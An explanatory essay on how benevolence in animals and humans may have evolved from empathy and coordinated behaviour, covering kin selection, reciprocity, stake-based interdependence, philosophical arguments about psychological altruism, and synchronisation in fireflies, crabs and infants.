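# How benevolence may have evolved from empathy and coordinated social behaviour

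## What are empathy, benevolence and mutual entrainment?

Benevolence is a disposition to want another's good for the other's sake, and to act on that desire. One explanation of how it evolved traces it to empathy, the capacity to be affected by another's state or to understand it. On this view, empathy evolved from behaviour in which two animals have to adjust their actions to each other, such as grooming, sharing food, mating and rearing young.

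Impala, an African antelope, take turns grooming each other. Mooring and Hart (1993), in *Effects of relatedness, dominance, age, and association on reciprocal allogrooming*, observed a captive herd of 35. They describe grooming among wild impala as so frequent and so evenly returned that no other hoofed mammal matches it. Both animals benefit, but neither needs to want the other to benefit, since each may groom only because it gets groomed in return.

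Male chimpanzees seem to come close to that. Newton-Fisher and Kaburu (2017) found that they groom each other a little at a time, and even less at a time when a bystander outranks the current partner. A male was no more generous at the start of a session with a partner who had long returned his grooming well.

To be benevolent, one of the impala would have to register somehow how the other is faring and want it to fare better, and not only as a means to being groomed. It should therefore still want this when it is unlikely to be groomed in return. In *With a Little Help from a Friend* (2007), the primatologist Frans de Waal describes a more promising case. An arthritic old chimpanzee named Peony was struggling to climb up to a grooming session when an unrelated younger female put both hands on her behind and pushed her up. The push was the help Peony needed, and it brought the younger female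 no obvious benefit. But this is an anecdote, one of hundreds de Waal has collected, and the younger female may simply have wanted Peony's company.

### Helping, altruism and benevolence

*Helping* here means any behaviour that benefits another, whatever its motive. Much of the literature calls this prosocial behaviour. A monkey that picks parasites out of another's fur and eats them has helped, even if it only wanted food. Someone who gives a friend bad advice out of concern has not helped. Batson, Lishner and colleagues (2009), in *The Oxford Handbook of Positive Psychology*, also use "helping" for the behaviour and keep "altruism" for the motive.

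Biologists use "altruism" differently, and *biological altruism* is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines both effects in terms of expected offspring and requires no intention to help, so an organism without a mind can be altruistic in this sense. A mother bear that risks her life for her cubs usually is not, because raising cubs is part of her own reproduction.

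*Psychological altruism* is helping that has the other's welfare as its final aim, not only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates the difference with someone who wants an espresso and therefore wants to go to Main Street, where they believe the best one is. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, and would vanish if the espresso bar closed. Psychological egoists hold that every desire for another's good is instrumental in the same way, and ultimately aims at some benefit to oneself. If the mother bear wants her cubs to be safe for their own sake, she is a psychological altruist but not a biological one.

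Benevolence is a disposition, so it is more than one altruistic act. It requires neither sacrifice nor purely altruistic motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a sick man who cannot use his theatre ticket and calls the box office so that someone else can have it. He loses nothing, and his motive is wholly altruistic. A driver who slows down near children partly for their sake and partly for fear of punishment also acts altruistically.

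### Empathy and related states

Definitions of empathy differ widely. The psychologist Daniel Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy* (2009), distinguishes eight phenomena that go by the name, and treats them as separate psychological states, not as parts of one thing. A common narrow definition comes from de Vignemont and Singer, and *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) adopts it. It has four conditions:

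- the observer has a feeling;
- the feeling is similar to another's;
- observing or imagining the other's feeling brought it about;
- the observer knows that the other is its source.

Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, find a similar definition too narrow. In their example, Peter is angry because he thinks someone has treated him unfairly. Anne thinks the treatment was fair enough, but she feels sorry for him. Newen and colleagues would call this empathy, although Anne does not share Peter's anger. They prefer to compare species on five dimensions. Three concern what the animal registers (the other's feeling, situation and thoughts), and two concern how flexible and how well coordinated its response is.

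From here on, "empathy" means being affected by another's state or understanding it. This definition is broad enough to cover very different species. It leaves out the response, which Newen and colleagues include, because whether an animal that registers another's distress goes on to help should be determined by observation. Since the term is so broad, "rats have empathy" is not very informative, and most claims need narrower terms.

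*Emotional contagion* occurs when an individual perceives another's emotional state and enters the same kind of state as a result. For example, a rat that sees another rat freeze in fear may become afraid too. If it copied the posture without becoming afraid, that would be mimicry. Contagion doesn't imply concern, since the observing rat may be afraid without caring about the other.

*Empathic concern* is feeling for someone in need, without necessarily feeling what they feel. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (2021) explains that, in Batson's version of the idea, the two people's feelings need to match only in being good or bad. For example, one person may be in pain while the other feels tenderness or sorrow. Anne feels concern for Peter without contagion. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* allows for such cases, since concern can come from taking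 another's perspective as well as from sharing a feeling.

*Personal distress is one's own discomfort at another's distress. A passenger upset by a crying child can end the discomfort by comforting the child or by moving to another carriage. If the passenger comforts the child, an onlooker cannot easily tell whether the motive is personal distress or concern. *The multiple facets of empathy* points out that contagion involves no distinction between self and other. The observer therefore does not attribute the feeling to the other animal, which is why contagion can lead to personal distress.

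Helping can also occur without contagion or concern. Newen and colleagues mention an anaesthetist who sees that a patient is afraid of the injection and calms the patient. The anaesthetist need not feel fear, and may be acting from professional habit. *Why help others?* (2023), a review of work on rodents and young children, lists three motives that can produce the same helpful act: concern for the other, relief of one's own distress, and the reward of social contact.

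### Ultimate and proximate explanation

An *ultimate explanation* of a behaviour gives the reason selection favoured it, while a *proximate explanation* gives the mechanism that produces it in the animal now. De Waal illustrates the difference with sex, which evolved because it leads to offspring. As far as anyone knows, animals do not connect the two, so they cannot be having sex in order to reproduce. De Waal calls this separation between motive and evolutionary function motivational autonomy, and applies it to helping. An animal cannot help for the sake of a benefit it cannot foresee, so helping may have benefited the helper's ancestors without the helper being selfish.

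This argument is stronger for rescues than for grooming. Chimpanzees cannot swim, and one male in a zoo drowned while trying to save an infant from a moat. He seems unlikely to have expected anything in return. A grooming partner may groom back at once, and an animal could easily learn to expect this. Even when the payoff comes much later, the argument rules out only that payoff as the motive, and the helper might still be seeking company or relief.

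Some philosophers think that the origin of a desire also matters. According to *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz call a wish for another's good "non-classically" altruistic if an animal acquired it because having it brought rewards. Under the definition above, a wish is benevolent if its final aim is the other's good, wherever the wish came from.

### Two senses of mutual entrainment

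In the strict sense, *mutual entrainment* means that two rhythms adjust to each other until they keep a fixed relation. Fireflies are the usual example. Each flashes at its own rhythm but shifts its timing a little towards the flashes around it, so the group tends to flash together. Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues, in *Rhythms of interaction* (2026), call this true synchronization. Each party must have its own rhythm, and the coordination must come from the interaction, not from an outside pacemaker or coincidence.

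A simple textbook model makes "fixed relation" precise. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the points that two fireflies have reached in their cycles, ω₁ and ω₂ their natural speeds, and K the strength with which each adjusts to the other:

dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the rate at which the gap φ = θ₁ − θ₂ changes:

dφ/dt = (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2K sin φ

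The gap can settle at a constant value only if the natural speeds differ by no more than 2K. If they differ by more, the fireflies keep drifting in and out of step.

In the loose sense, mutual entrainment is any exchange in which each partner's next act depends on what the other does. Hamilton and colleagues call this turn-responsiveness, and it needs no driving rhythm. Conversation is one example, and grooming among vervet monkeys is probably another. Van de Waal, Spinelli and colleagues reason in *Negotiations over Grooming in Wild Vervet Monkeys* that the groomer and the groomed are unlikely to want a bout of exactly the same length, so the length observers record probably reflects some form of negotiation.

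A cinema audience is not mutually entrained, because the film drives everyone's attention and nobody has to adjust to anybody else. Hamilton and colleagues call this simply "entrainment", so readers have to check which meaning each paper uses. Measurements do not always distinguish it from mutual entrainment. The phase-locking value, a common statistic, is high whenever the timing difference between two signals stays constant, so two people tapping to the same drum can score as high as two people who are following each other.

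Grooming, food sharing and mating mostly fit only the loose sense of entrainment. Hamilton and colleagues cite studies that link synchrony to liking and cooperation in people, but findings about keeping time together cannot be assumed to apply to taking turns, or vice versa. Animals can also share an emotional state without sharing a rhythm. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (2023) reports that rodents freeze more when a companion freezes more, but they do not freeze at the same moments or copy a shocked companion's jumps.

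A *bond* is a lasting preference for a particular partner, shown across many situations. Bonded partners can take turns less strictly than unfamiliar ones. Surbeck and Hohmann (2015) found that unrelated wild male bonobos who spent more time together returned grooming less evenly within a session than less familiar males did. Near-strangers may also alternate strictly without having a bond.

Two agents are *coupled* when a change in one's state directly changes the other's, so that one's need partly becomes the other's. For example, two climbers on one rope are coupled because if one slips, the other is in danger too, whether or not they like each other. A spectator who is horrified by the fall is also affected, but only because they see it and care about what happens.

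### Darwin's account

Charles Darwin gave the first evolutionary version of the idea. In a private notebook quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he wrote that the parental, conjugal and social instincts consist of "a feeling of love & sympathy or benevolence" towards their object. He later set out the steps in *The Descent of Man* (1871).

Darwin thought that the pleasure animals take in company was probably an extension of the affection between parents and offspring. He reasoned that where animals gained from living close together, those that enjoyed company most would best escape danger, while those that cared least for their companions would die in greater numbers. He thought it hopeless to speculate about how parental affection began, though he attributed much of it to natural selection.

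Social animals also help each other. Horses nibble and cows lick each other where it itches, and monkeys pick thorns out of each other's fur. Darwin's list includes a heroic case, in which a large male baboon walks back towards a pack of dogs to fetch a stranded young one. Darwin left out insects, though he granted that they help each other in many important ways.

Darwin distinguished sympathy from love, since a mother can love her sleeping infant without having anything to sympathise with. Adam Smith and others had argued that sympathy arises because seeing another's pain revives the memory of our own. Darwin objected that this does not explain why the suffering of someone we love moves us so much more than a stranger's. He concluded that sympathy had become an instinct directed at companions, and that communities with the most sympathetic members would rear the most offspring.

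Social instincts become a moral sense only with intellect. These instincts are always present, while hunger or the urge to migrate comes and goes. An animal that could remember following a passing urge over a lasting instinct would feel dissatisfied. The second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874) describes a migrating bird that deserts its nestlings; with a memory like ours, it would feel "an agony of remorse" at the end of the journey. Language then lets the community state what it expects of its members, and habit strengthens the instincts. As reason and experience grow, sympathy widens to people of all races and finally to other animals.

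Much of Darwin's evidence is anecdotal, and some of it is guesswork based on anecdotes. For example, a traveller found a fat, blind old pelican on a salt lake in Utah, and Darwin inferred that its companions had been feeding it. But he also reported herds that drive out a wounded member or gore it to death.

Darwin's concept of the moral sense also differs from benevolence. He wrote that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. He described grooming as something social animals do for each other, but he did not argue that it creates the feeling between them.

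### The five claims

Later writers have taken up parts of this account. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (2023) presents the idea that empathy evolved to promote the care of helpless young and that primates later extended it to members of their group. Batson also models human concern on parental care, and notes in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that people extend this concern even to pets. In *Putting the altruism back into altruism* (2008), de Waal starts from the perception-action model, in which perceiving another's emotion produces a matching one. He argues that concern grew out of this mechanism as cognition increased.

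None of these accounts covers the whole route from coordinated behaviour to benevolence. Laid out in full, the route depends on five claims:

1. Selection can favour a motive to help.
2. Coordinated behaviour makes partners matter to each other.
3. One animal's state comes to affect another's.
4. That shared state moves the second animal to help.
5. The resulting motive amounts to benevolence and can reach beyond partners.

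The claim about selection is an ultimate explanation, and the next three are proximate ones. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Fear may spread through a group of rats without any of them helping, and two impala may groom each other for years while caring about each other only as groomers. The last claim is partly philosophical, since counting helpful acts cannot by itself settle whether an animal wanted the other's good for the other's sake. The claim about coordination is the one Darwin did not make. If it is false, concern for others could still have grown out of parental care, as he supposed.

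## Why would natural selection favour an animal that cares about another?

An animal that gives up food, time or safety to help another has less left for its own young, so a tendency to help should die out unless something makes up for the loss. Biologists have found three things that can: the recipient may be a relative, it may return the favour, or the helper may depend on the recipient's survival. To compare them, suppose that an act of help leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring over its lifetime, on average, and the recipient with 3 more.

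### Relatives

A gene that leads animals to help their siblings can spread even if the helpers have fewer offspring, because the siblings often carry the same gene. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when this pays. As *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* explains, selection favours helping when

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is the chance that the two share a given gene variant, over and above the chance for two individuals picked at random from the population. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

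If the recipient is a full sibling, rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the one offspring the helper loses, so selection favours helping. For a cousin, rB is only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and the cousin would have to gain more than 8 offspring for selection to favour helping. Helping the sibling is biological altruism because the helper ends up with one offspring fewer, and Hamilton's rule explains how such altruism can spread.

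The size of the benefit, B, matters as well as relatedness. *Megaponera* ants, which raid termite colonies, do not help injured colony mates that are too old. An old worker probably has little left to contribute, which would make B small.

### Returned favours

Between unrelated animals r is zero, so selection does not favour helping under Hamilton's rule. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that such help can still evolve if the recipient is likely to return it. Let p be the chance that the recipient later gives back help worth 3. The helper's expected return is 3p, and selection favours helping if this is more than the 1 that the helper loses, which requires p to be above one third. Helping a partner that reciprocates half the time returns 1.5 on average, the same value as helping a full sibling, while helping one that reciprocates one time in five returns 0.6, which is a net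 loss.

The partner faces the same trade-off when its turn to help comes, so reciprocity works best between animals that keep meeting. Giving help in small amounts also limits an animal's loss if its partner leaves, which may be why male chimpanzees groom each other a little at a time. The animals do not need to calculate any of this. In theoretical models, even a rule as simple as "help anyone after someone helps you" can keep cooperation stable.

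### A stake in the partner

A helper may also gain simply because the recipient stays alive and well. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives the example of a tree that shades the animals beneath it. The animals benefit if the tree survives, although it cannot notice or respond to their help.

Gilbert Roberts wrote in 2005 of one animal's "stake" in another. Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, use the term *fitness interdependence* for the way organisms affect each other's success in passing on their genes. Their examples are mates, partners who pool risks, and brothers-in-arms. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* gives the condition for helping, which looks much like Hamilton's:

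sb > c

Here b and c are again benefit and cost, and s is the helper's stake, the share of the recipient's gain that comes back to the helper. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, selection favours helping only if the stake is above one third. Two mates who raise young together might each have a stake of 0.5 in the other, so the helper gets back 1.5. In a large herd, an animal's stake in any one companion might be 0.01, so it gets back only 0.03. Between rivals the stake is negative. At −0.2, an animal that helped a rival would lose 0.6 on top of the cost of 1.

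Relatives by marriage can have a stake in each other's welfare without common ancestry. A woman and her husband's mother are usually unrelated, but both are related to the woman's children. Dyble, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inclusive fitness for in-laws*, derive a coefficient of shared reproductive interest that covers such cases.

Interdependent animals are coupled like the two climbers on one rope, but through their reproductive success. If sb is greater than c, the helper has more offspring than it would have had without helping, so its help is not biological altruism. The same is true of reciprocity when it increases the helper's number of offspring.

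Interdependence comes closer than reciprocity to favouring benevolence. A reciprocator benefits from what its partner will do in return, while an interdependent animal benefits from its partner's welfare itself. *Cooperating to show that you care* points out that such an animal may therefore help unconditionally, even when nobody sees it. But it may still not care about its partner for the partner's own sake, just as a dairy farmer may keep the herd healthy only for the milk.

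### Why these rules leave the motive open

The three rules depend on how helping affects the number of offspring, not on why an animal helps. Three animals might each pull a drowning sibling out of the water, one by reflex when it hears a cry, another because it wants the noise to stop, and the third because it wants its sibling to live. If they help equally often and with the same loss to their own reproduction, Hamilton's rule makes the same prediction for all three.

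Biological altruism can even come from hostility. De Waal mentions the honeybee that dies stinging an intruder to defend the hive, probably out of aggression. In *The Ways of Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz (2018) give the simpler example of cells in a body, which often benefit other cells to their own detriment. They argue that the default explanation of helping should be an automatic mechanism rather than egoism or altruism, because such mechanisms evolved before desires and are easier for evolution to produce.

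Even an animal that has desires cannot compute r, p or s. It needs a mechanism that makes it help roughly when natural selection would favour helping, and quite different mechanisms could do this. In people, a sense of closeness may be part of such a mechanism. *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* notes that people cannot know for certain how interdependent they are with someone else, and that feelings of closeness and oneness serve as cues.

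To show that selection favoured a wish for another's good, one has to show more than that helping was advantageous. An animal with this wish must also have helped more reliably than an animal with some other motive, or needed less effort to decide when and how to help.

### Sober and Wilson's argument

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried to do this in *Unto Others* (1998). They chose human parents as their example, because parents who neglect their children risk having no grandchildren and selection has almost certainly shaped parental care. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, sets out their argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

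1. Parents look after their children because they want them to do well, and natural selection helped to shape this desire.
2. The desire may be ultimate, or it may only serve the parent's own pleasure and freedom from pain. A parent may also have both kinds of motive.
3. Selection can choose only among mechanisms that are available. Among those, it tends to favour the more reliable ones and the ones that take less energy to build and run.
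4. An ultimate desire for the child's good was no less likely to be available than the self-interested alternative, and it took no more energy.
5. The ultimate desire makes a parent more reliable.
6. So selection probably gave parents an ultimate desire for their children's good, perhaps alongside self-interested ones.

The argument depends mostly on reliability. Sober and Wilson describe a self-interested parent that feels personal distress when it believes its child is in trouble, and helps in order to feel better. They see several ways this could fail. The belief might sometimes cause no distress, or too little to outweigh pleasures such as chocolate ice cream and a massage. A parent that simply wants the child to be well does not depend on this link between belief and feeling.

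Stich replies that selection has relied on such links elsewhere. Seeing a tiger on the path has to cause intense fear, far more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could in principle have given animals an unemotional desire to take cover, but it gave them fear. An altruistic parent also needs some fine-tuning, because its desire for the child's good must usually outweigh its other ultimate desires.

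Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are better than one. If concern for the child and personal distress each led a parent to help 90% of the time, and they failed independently, a parent with both would fail to help only 1% of the time. Stich accepts that backups make a system more reliable but points out that they also have drawbacks. People have no spare heart or liver, although a spare would save lives. Sober and Wilson do not show that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks.

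Their remaining argument, which is better, is that someone who wants one thing only as a means to another tends to stop wanting it when it doesn't work. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child in order to feel better, and feels worse in the morning, might conclude that looking after the child doesn't bring relief, and do less of it next time. Stich notes that the parent might instead conclude that they had tried the wrong remedy, and keep trying to help. But the parent could still lose the belief that helping brings relief, and then the care would stop.

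### Stich's objection

Some mental states function like beliefs but hardly change in response to evidence. According to Chomsky and his followers, people speak by following grammatical rules represented in their minds, and a speaker with mistaken theories about those rules still speaks the same way. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think infants have built-in assumptions about physical objects, which continue to affect people's performance after they have learned better. Stich calls such states *sub-doxastic*, meaning roughly that they lie below the level of belief, though they can take part in reasoning.

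If selection had fixed the parent's belief in this way, a bad night could not change it. The parent would always want to help its child, but only for the sake of its own comfort. It would be as reliable as the altruist, so selection would not favour the altruist for its reliability.

A self-interested parent would still need the right belief. If it already feels bad and believes that helping will end its distress, it may discover that walking away also ends it, often with less effort. Stich describes another self-interested parent, which expects to feel bad later unless it does what is best for the child. If that belief is fixed, the parent won't see walking away as a solution. Sober and Wilson's worry that the child's trouble might cause too little distress does not apply here either, since this parent does not need to be distressed yet.

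The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that only an altruist would be reliable enough. Stich argues only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled out the possibility that parents are self-interested in this way.

### Schulz's argument from efficiency

The philosopher Armin Schulz accepts that the two parents could behave identically, and compares how much effort their ways of deciding take. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither* (2013), he argues that animals benefit from having beliefs and desires rather than reflexes because beliefs and desires simplify complicated decisions. A fixed belief that helping is good for oneself simplifies little, because it turns the same selfish desire into the same desire to help every time. Schulz concludes that such a belief would be only a "temporary stepping stone", and that selection would eventually replace it with either a direct desire for the other's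 good or a reflex.

Stich's own examples give Schulz some support. A fixed grammatical rule helps a speaker produce any number of new sentences, whereas the parent's fixed belief has only one use. But a useless step can persist if it barely reduces fitness, because selection against it will be weak. And if ancestral parents already avoided pain, a mechanism that made their child's troubles painful to them may have been the easiest one to evolve.

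Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, applies the argument to egoists in general. An egoist who sees another in trouble has to work out whether helping would be good for itself, and then how to help. A non-egoist can start with how to help, so it often decides faster and with less attention. But Schulz does not claim that all non-egoists are altruists. The same pressure could also produce animals that help by reflex or have learned to help whoever reciprocates.

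A desire has an advantage over a reflex when the right way to help varies. Piccinini and Schulz expect selection to favour altruistic desires where the need is easy to recognise, helping is valuable and takes little from the helper, and situations are too varied for a fixed response. Helping offspring, mates or injured group members often meets these conditions. For example, a parent that wants its infant to be well can feed it when it is hungry and warm it when it is cold. They expect animals to learn whom to care about when the value of helping depends on local conditions that last for a lifetime but change between generations. They suggest this may apply to social animals such as vampire bats.

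Piccinini and Schulz also argue that egoists would miss opportunities to help relatives. In the sibling example, the helper loses one offspring and gets none back, so an animal whose sense of its own well-being tracked its own reproduction would refuse to help. They consider it implausible that the egoist's sense of well-being would track its relatives' reproduction too. Their dismissal seems hasty, because an animal that feels bad when its sibling is in trouble has such a sense of well-being, and could be as selfish as Sober and Wilson's parent.

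These arguments make it plausible that selection sometimes favoured a direct wish for another's good, but they do not show that it usually did. None of them rests on measurements of how often each kind of parent fails or how much energy its decisions take, and Piccinini and Schulz say that their case is not conclusive. The arguments are enough to support a claim about what selection *can* favour. Whether a particular species has the wish depends on how its members behave.

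The dispute between altruism and hedonism may also matter less for other species. Stich's distressed parent has to know that it feels bad and believe that its child's need is the reason, which seems unlikely in an impala. In many animals, the realistic alternatives to concern are probably reflexes, learned habits and attraction to company.

### Care for non-relatives

Benevolence can extend to individuals who are unrelated to the helper and will never return the help. De Waal explains this by motivational autonomy, meaning that animals don't have the evolutionary benefit in mind when they help, just as they don't when they have sex. He thinks sensitivity to others' distress probably began with the care of young, and that animals could then extend it to other individuals. Mammals still give distress calls as adults, for example, and primates often lick and clean each other's wounds.

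Saying that the motive to care is independent of its evolutionary function mostly redescribes care for non-relatives rather than explaining it. Nearly every motive is independent in this way, since a hungry animal wants food, not descendants. De Waal writes of behaviour becoming disconnected from its evolutionary goals, but even the first animals to mate presumably did not have offspring in mind. An explanation has to show why the motive to care extends as widely as it does. A mother could care about her young for their own sake, with no thought of her genes, and still be indifferent to other animals' young.

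Imperfect recognition is a better explanation. Animals cannot perceive relatedness directly, so they rely on cues such as a cry or a familiar smell, which a stranger may also give. Suppose an animal helps whoever cries nearby, and that 80% of the callers are full siblings and the rest are unrelated. Average relatedness is then 0.4, and an act of help is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the helper loses. Selection favours helping every caller, strangers included, as long as telling them apart is hard or takes a lot of effort. If only half the callers are siblings, the figure falls to 0.75, and selection favours an animal that is more selective or doesn't help at all. Helping every caller breaks even when two thirds of them are siblings.

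This explanation also requires empathy to be advantageous on average, as de Waal accepts. Some of his evidence fits this requirement. For example, male macaques injured while trying to enter a new group often return for a time to the group they were born in, where others are more likely to clean their wounds.

De Waal also argues that an animal could not learn that helping brings rewards unless it had first helped spontaneously. The animal must have helped before it could learn this, but it need not have been trying to help. It might have been seeking company or food, and might have repeated the act because it was rewarded.

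A desire that began as a means to something else can also become independent of it within a lifetime. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, describes a teenager, Tom, who runs every day because he wants to make the Olympic team. Tom later realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run, and no longer as a means to anything. Stich thinks such cases are likely unless the mind keeps track of why it formed each desire and deletes the desire when the reason goes. He argues that if a person still wants another to do well after they stop believing it will bring them anything else, both sides of the debate over altruism would call that desire ultimate, even if it began as a means.

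Unlike de Waal's general claim, this is a mechanism, and it could apply to animals. A monkey might first value a partner for its grooming and still want the partner to be well once it is too old to groom. To test this, researchers would have to rule out the possibility that the monkey keeps helping out of habit, without wanting its partner to be well.

Culture may explain some human altruism. Almost all the participants in Batson's experiments were American college students, so Stich doubts that the results show what humans in general are like. If people have evolved to adopt their community's norms as ends in themselves, those whose norms require helping may come to want to help for its own sake, while people elsewhere do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, an ultimate desire to comply with a norm is usually neither egoistic nor altruistic. A person who helps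 only because the rules require it does not yet want the other's good. Stich allows that selection could have built in a parent's desire for its child's good while people acquired other altruistic desires from their culture.

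## Does moving in time with another create concern for it?

The second of the five claims is that coordinated behaviour makes partners matter to each other. Animals that lock their rhythms together are coordinated in the strictest sense. If coordination alone were enough to create concern, they should care more about each other than animals that do not keep time.

### How two rhythms lock

In the earlier model of two fireflies, the gap φ between them changes at the rate (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2K sin φ. Suppose one firefly would flash 1.10 times a second on its own and the other 1.00 times. A full cycle is 2π radians, so their natural speeds differ by 2π × 0.10 = 0.628 radians a second. This difference pushes the faster firefly ahead, while their adjustments to each other pull them back together.

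If K is 0.5, the pull can be as strong as 2K = 1, which is more than enough. The gap stops changing when sin φ = 0.628, at about 39 degrees. If the faster firefly gets slightly further ahead, the pull exceeds the push and the gap shrinks again. Once the gap is steady, both flash 1.05 times a second, midway between their natural rates, and the faster one flashes about a tenth of a second before the other.

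If K is 0.3, the pull never exceeds 0.6, which is slightly too weak to cancel a push of 0.628, so the fireflies never lock. The faster one gains a whole cycle on the slower one about every 34 seconds, compared with every 10 seconds without any adjustment.

Both fireflies have to adjust for this to work. If only the slower one did, the strongest possible pull would be K, not 2K, and they would not lock even at K = 0.5.

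Real animals have similar limits. Henry, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *An ecological approach to measuring synchronization abilities across the animal kingdom*, expect an animal to synchronise only within a limited range of speeds around its own. The katydid *Mecopoda elongata*, a relative of crickets, chirps about 0.5 times a second and can keep up with 0.6 beats a second but no faster. A coqui treefrog calls about 0.4 times a second and can also keep up with 0.6, but at faster rates it calls on every second beat.

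Henry and colleagues point out that their definition of synchronisation also applies to a pendulum. The equation describes the fireflies' timing, not how well either is doing. When two animals are synchronised, one slows down if the other does, but one may starve without any loss to the other.

### Fireflies, katydids and fiddler crabs

In Southeast Asia, hundreds of male fireflies flash in unison, making a beacon that attracts females. Katydids and frogs call in choruses that are louder than any one caller, and a chorus may also protect its members from predators. A male can get these benefits without any concern for his neighbours.

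Synchrony may be a side effect of selection for something else. Greenfield and Roizen argued in 1993 that katydids chorus together because of female choice. Females tend to approach the male that calls first, so a male that calls just after a neighbour wastes his effort. If he restarts his cycle when he hears a neighbour, he has a better chance of being first next time. When all the males do this, their calls bunch together, although each would do better by calling ahead of the rest. Ravignani (2015), in *Evolving perceptual biases for antisynchrony*, describes this kind of synchrony as a by-product of selfish behaviour.

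The same explanation may hold for fiddler crabs. A male waves one enlarged claw, which can make up nearly half his weight, to attract females. Neighbouring males often wave together, even when no female is present. Araujo, Rorato and colleagues (2013), in *A Spatially Explicit Model of Synchronization in Fiddler Crab Waving Displays*, suggest that this may be a side effect of competing to wave first. They also mention other possible explanations that, like the first, don't involve concern: a group may attract more females, males may be assessing their competitors, or waving together may make each crab safer from predators.

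In their model, each crab's next claw position depends on its last position and the average position of the claws the crab can see. This rule is enough to produce the patches of synchronised neighbours that people observe on beaches.

Researchers have also tested female crabs with robotic males. Ravignani reports that females were equally likely to approach a group of robots that waved in unison and a group that alternated. Within a group, a robot that waved when the others were not waving was among the favourites. A male may therefore attract females by waving out of time with the others, which is hard to explain if males wave together to cooperate.

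Males that wave side by side are often rivals for the same females. Each probably has a negative stake in his neighbour's success, so selection would not favour helping him. Strict entrainment is therefore compatible with indifference and even competition.

### How timing might affect people

People might still be different, because they have feelings about their partners that timing could influence. Rennung and Göritz (2016), in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony*, review several ways this could happen.

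One explanation is that synchrony blurs the boundary between self and other. When someone claps, their brain predicts how the clap will look, sound and feel, and they recognise it as their own because the prediction comes true on time. If another person claps at the same moment, that clap also fits the prediction, so the clapper finds it harder to tell self from other. They may then start to favour the other person as they favour themselves.

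Synchrony may also make people pay more attention to a partner, since they remember more about someone they have moved in time with. It may feel good, so they associate the partner with that pleasure. Or they may take it as a sign that the group works well together, which gives each member a reason to expect cooperation from the others.

These mechanisms differ in how close they come to concern. Attention to a partner makes it easier to notice that they need help. Pleasure makes their company more appealing. Expecting cooperation gives even a selfish person a reason to cooperate. Blurring the distinction between self and partner seems to come closest, but a person who helps a partner as an extension of themselves may not want the partner's good for the partner's sake.

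### Walking in step

The best-known experiments are in *Synchrony and cooperation* (Wiltermuth and Heath, 2009). In the first, 30 people walked around a university campus in groups of three, some groups in step and others normally. They then filled in a questionnaire designed to convince them that the experiment was over.

A second experimenter then ran what looked like a separate study. Each member of the group chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, but anyone who chose a number above the lowest lost money. All three did best if everyone chose 7, but a player who expected someone else to choose 2 should also have chosen 2.

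The groups that had walked in step cooperated more. Rennung and Göritz express the size of such effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For cooperation in this experiment, g was 1.28, a very large effect, but with only 30 participants the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 2.04. In two further experiments, with 96 and 105 participants, g was 0.51 and 0.40, and the interval for the second included zero.

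The number game is a poor test of concern because someone who cares only about money will choose 7 if they trust the others to do so. The game was meant to measure what people expect of each other. Giving money away is a better test. *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony* describes an experiment in which people who had chanted in unison gave more to a collective pot. But the givers belong to the group the pot is for, so even this is not clearly a gift to someone else.

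### Bouncing infants

Infants are less likely than students to guess what an experimenter hopes to find. Cirelli, Einarson and Trainor (2014), in *Interpersonal synchrony increases prosocial behavior in infants*, tested 48 infants aged 14 months. An assistant held each infant facing an experimenter and gently bounced the infant to music, while the experimenter bounced either in time with the infant or out of time. Afterwards the infant had chances to help the experimenter, for example by handing back something she had dropped. Infants helped more if she had bounced in time with them.

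In a second experiment, the experimenter went down as the infant went up, and infants again helped more afterwards. Cirelli and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on how predictably the two movements go together, not on whether they match. Ravignani notes that the extra help came before the experimenter had tried to get the infant's attention.

However, the assistant bounced the infants and the music set the pace, so the infants were not entrained in the strict sense of adjusting their own movements to someone else's. If the effect is real, it comes from experiencing movements that go together and does not require the mutual adjustment in the firefly model.

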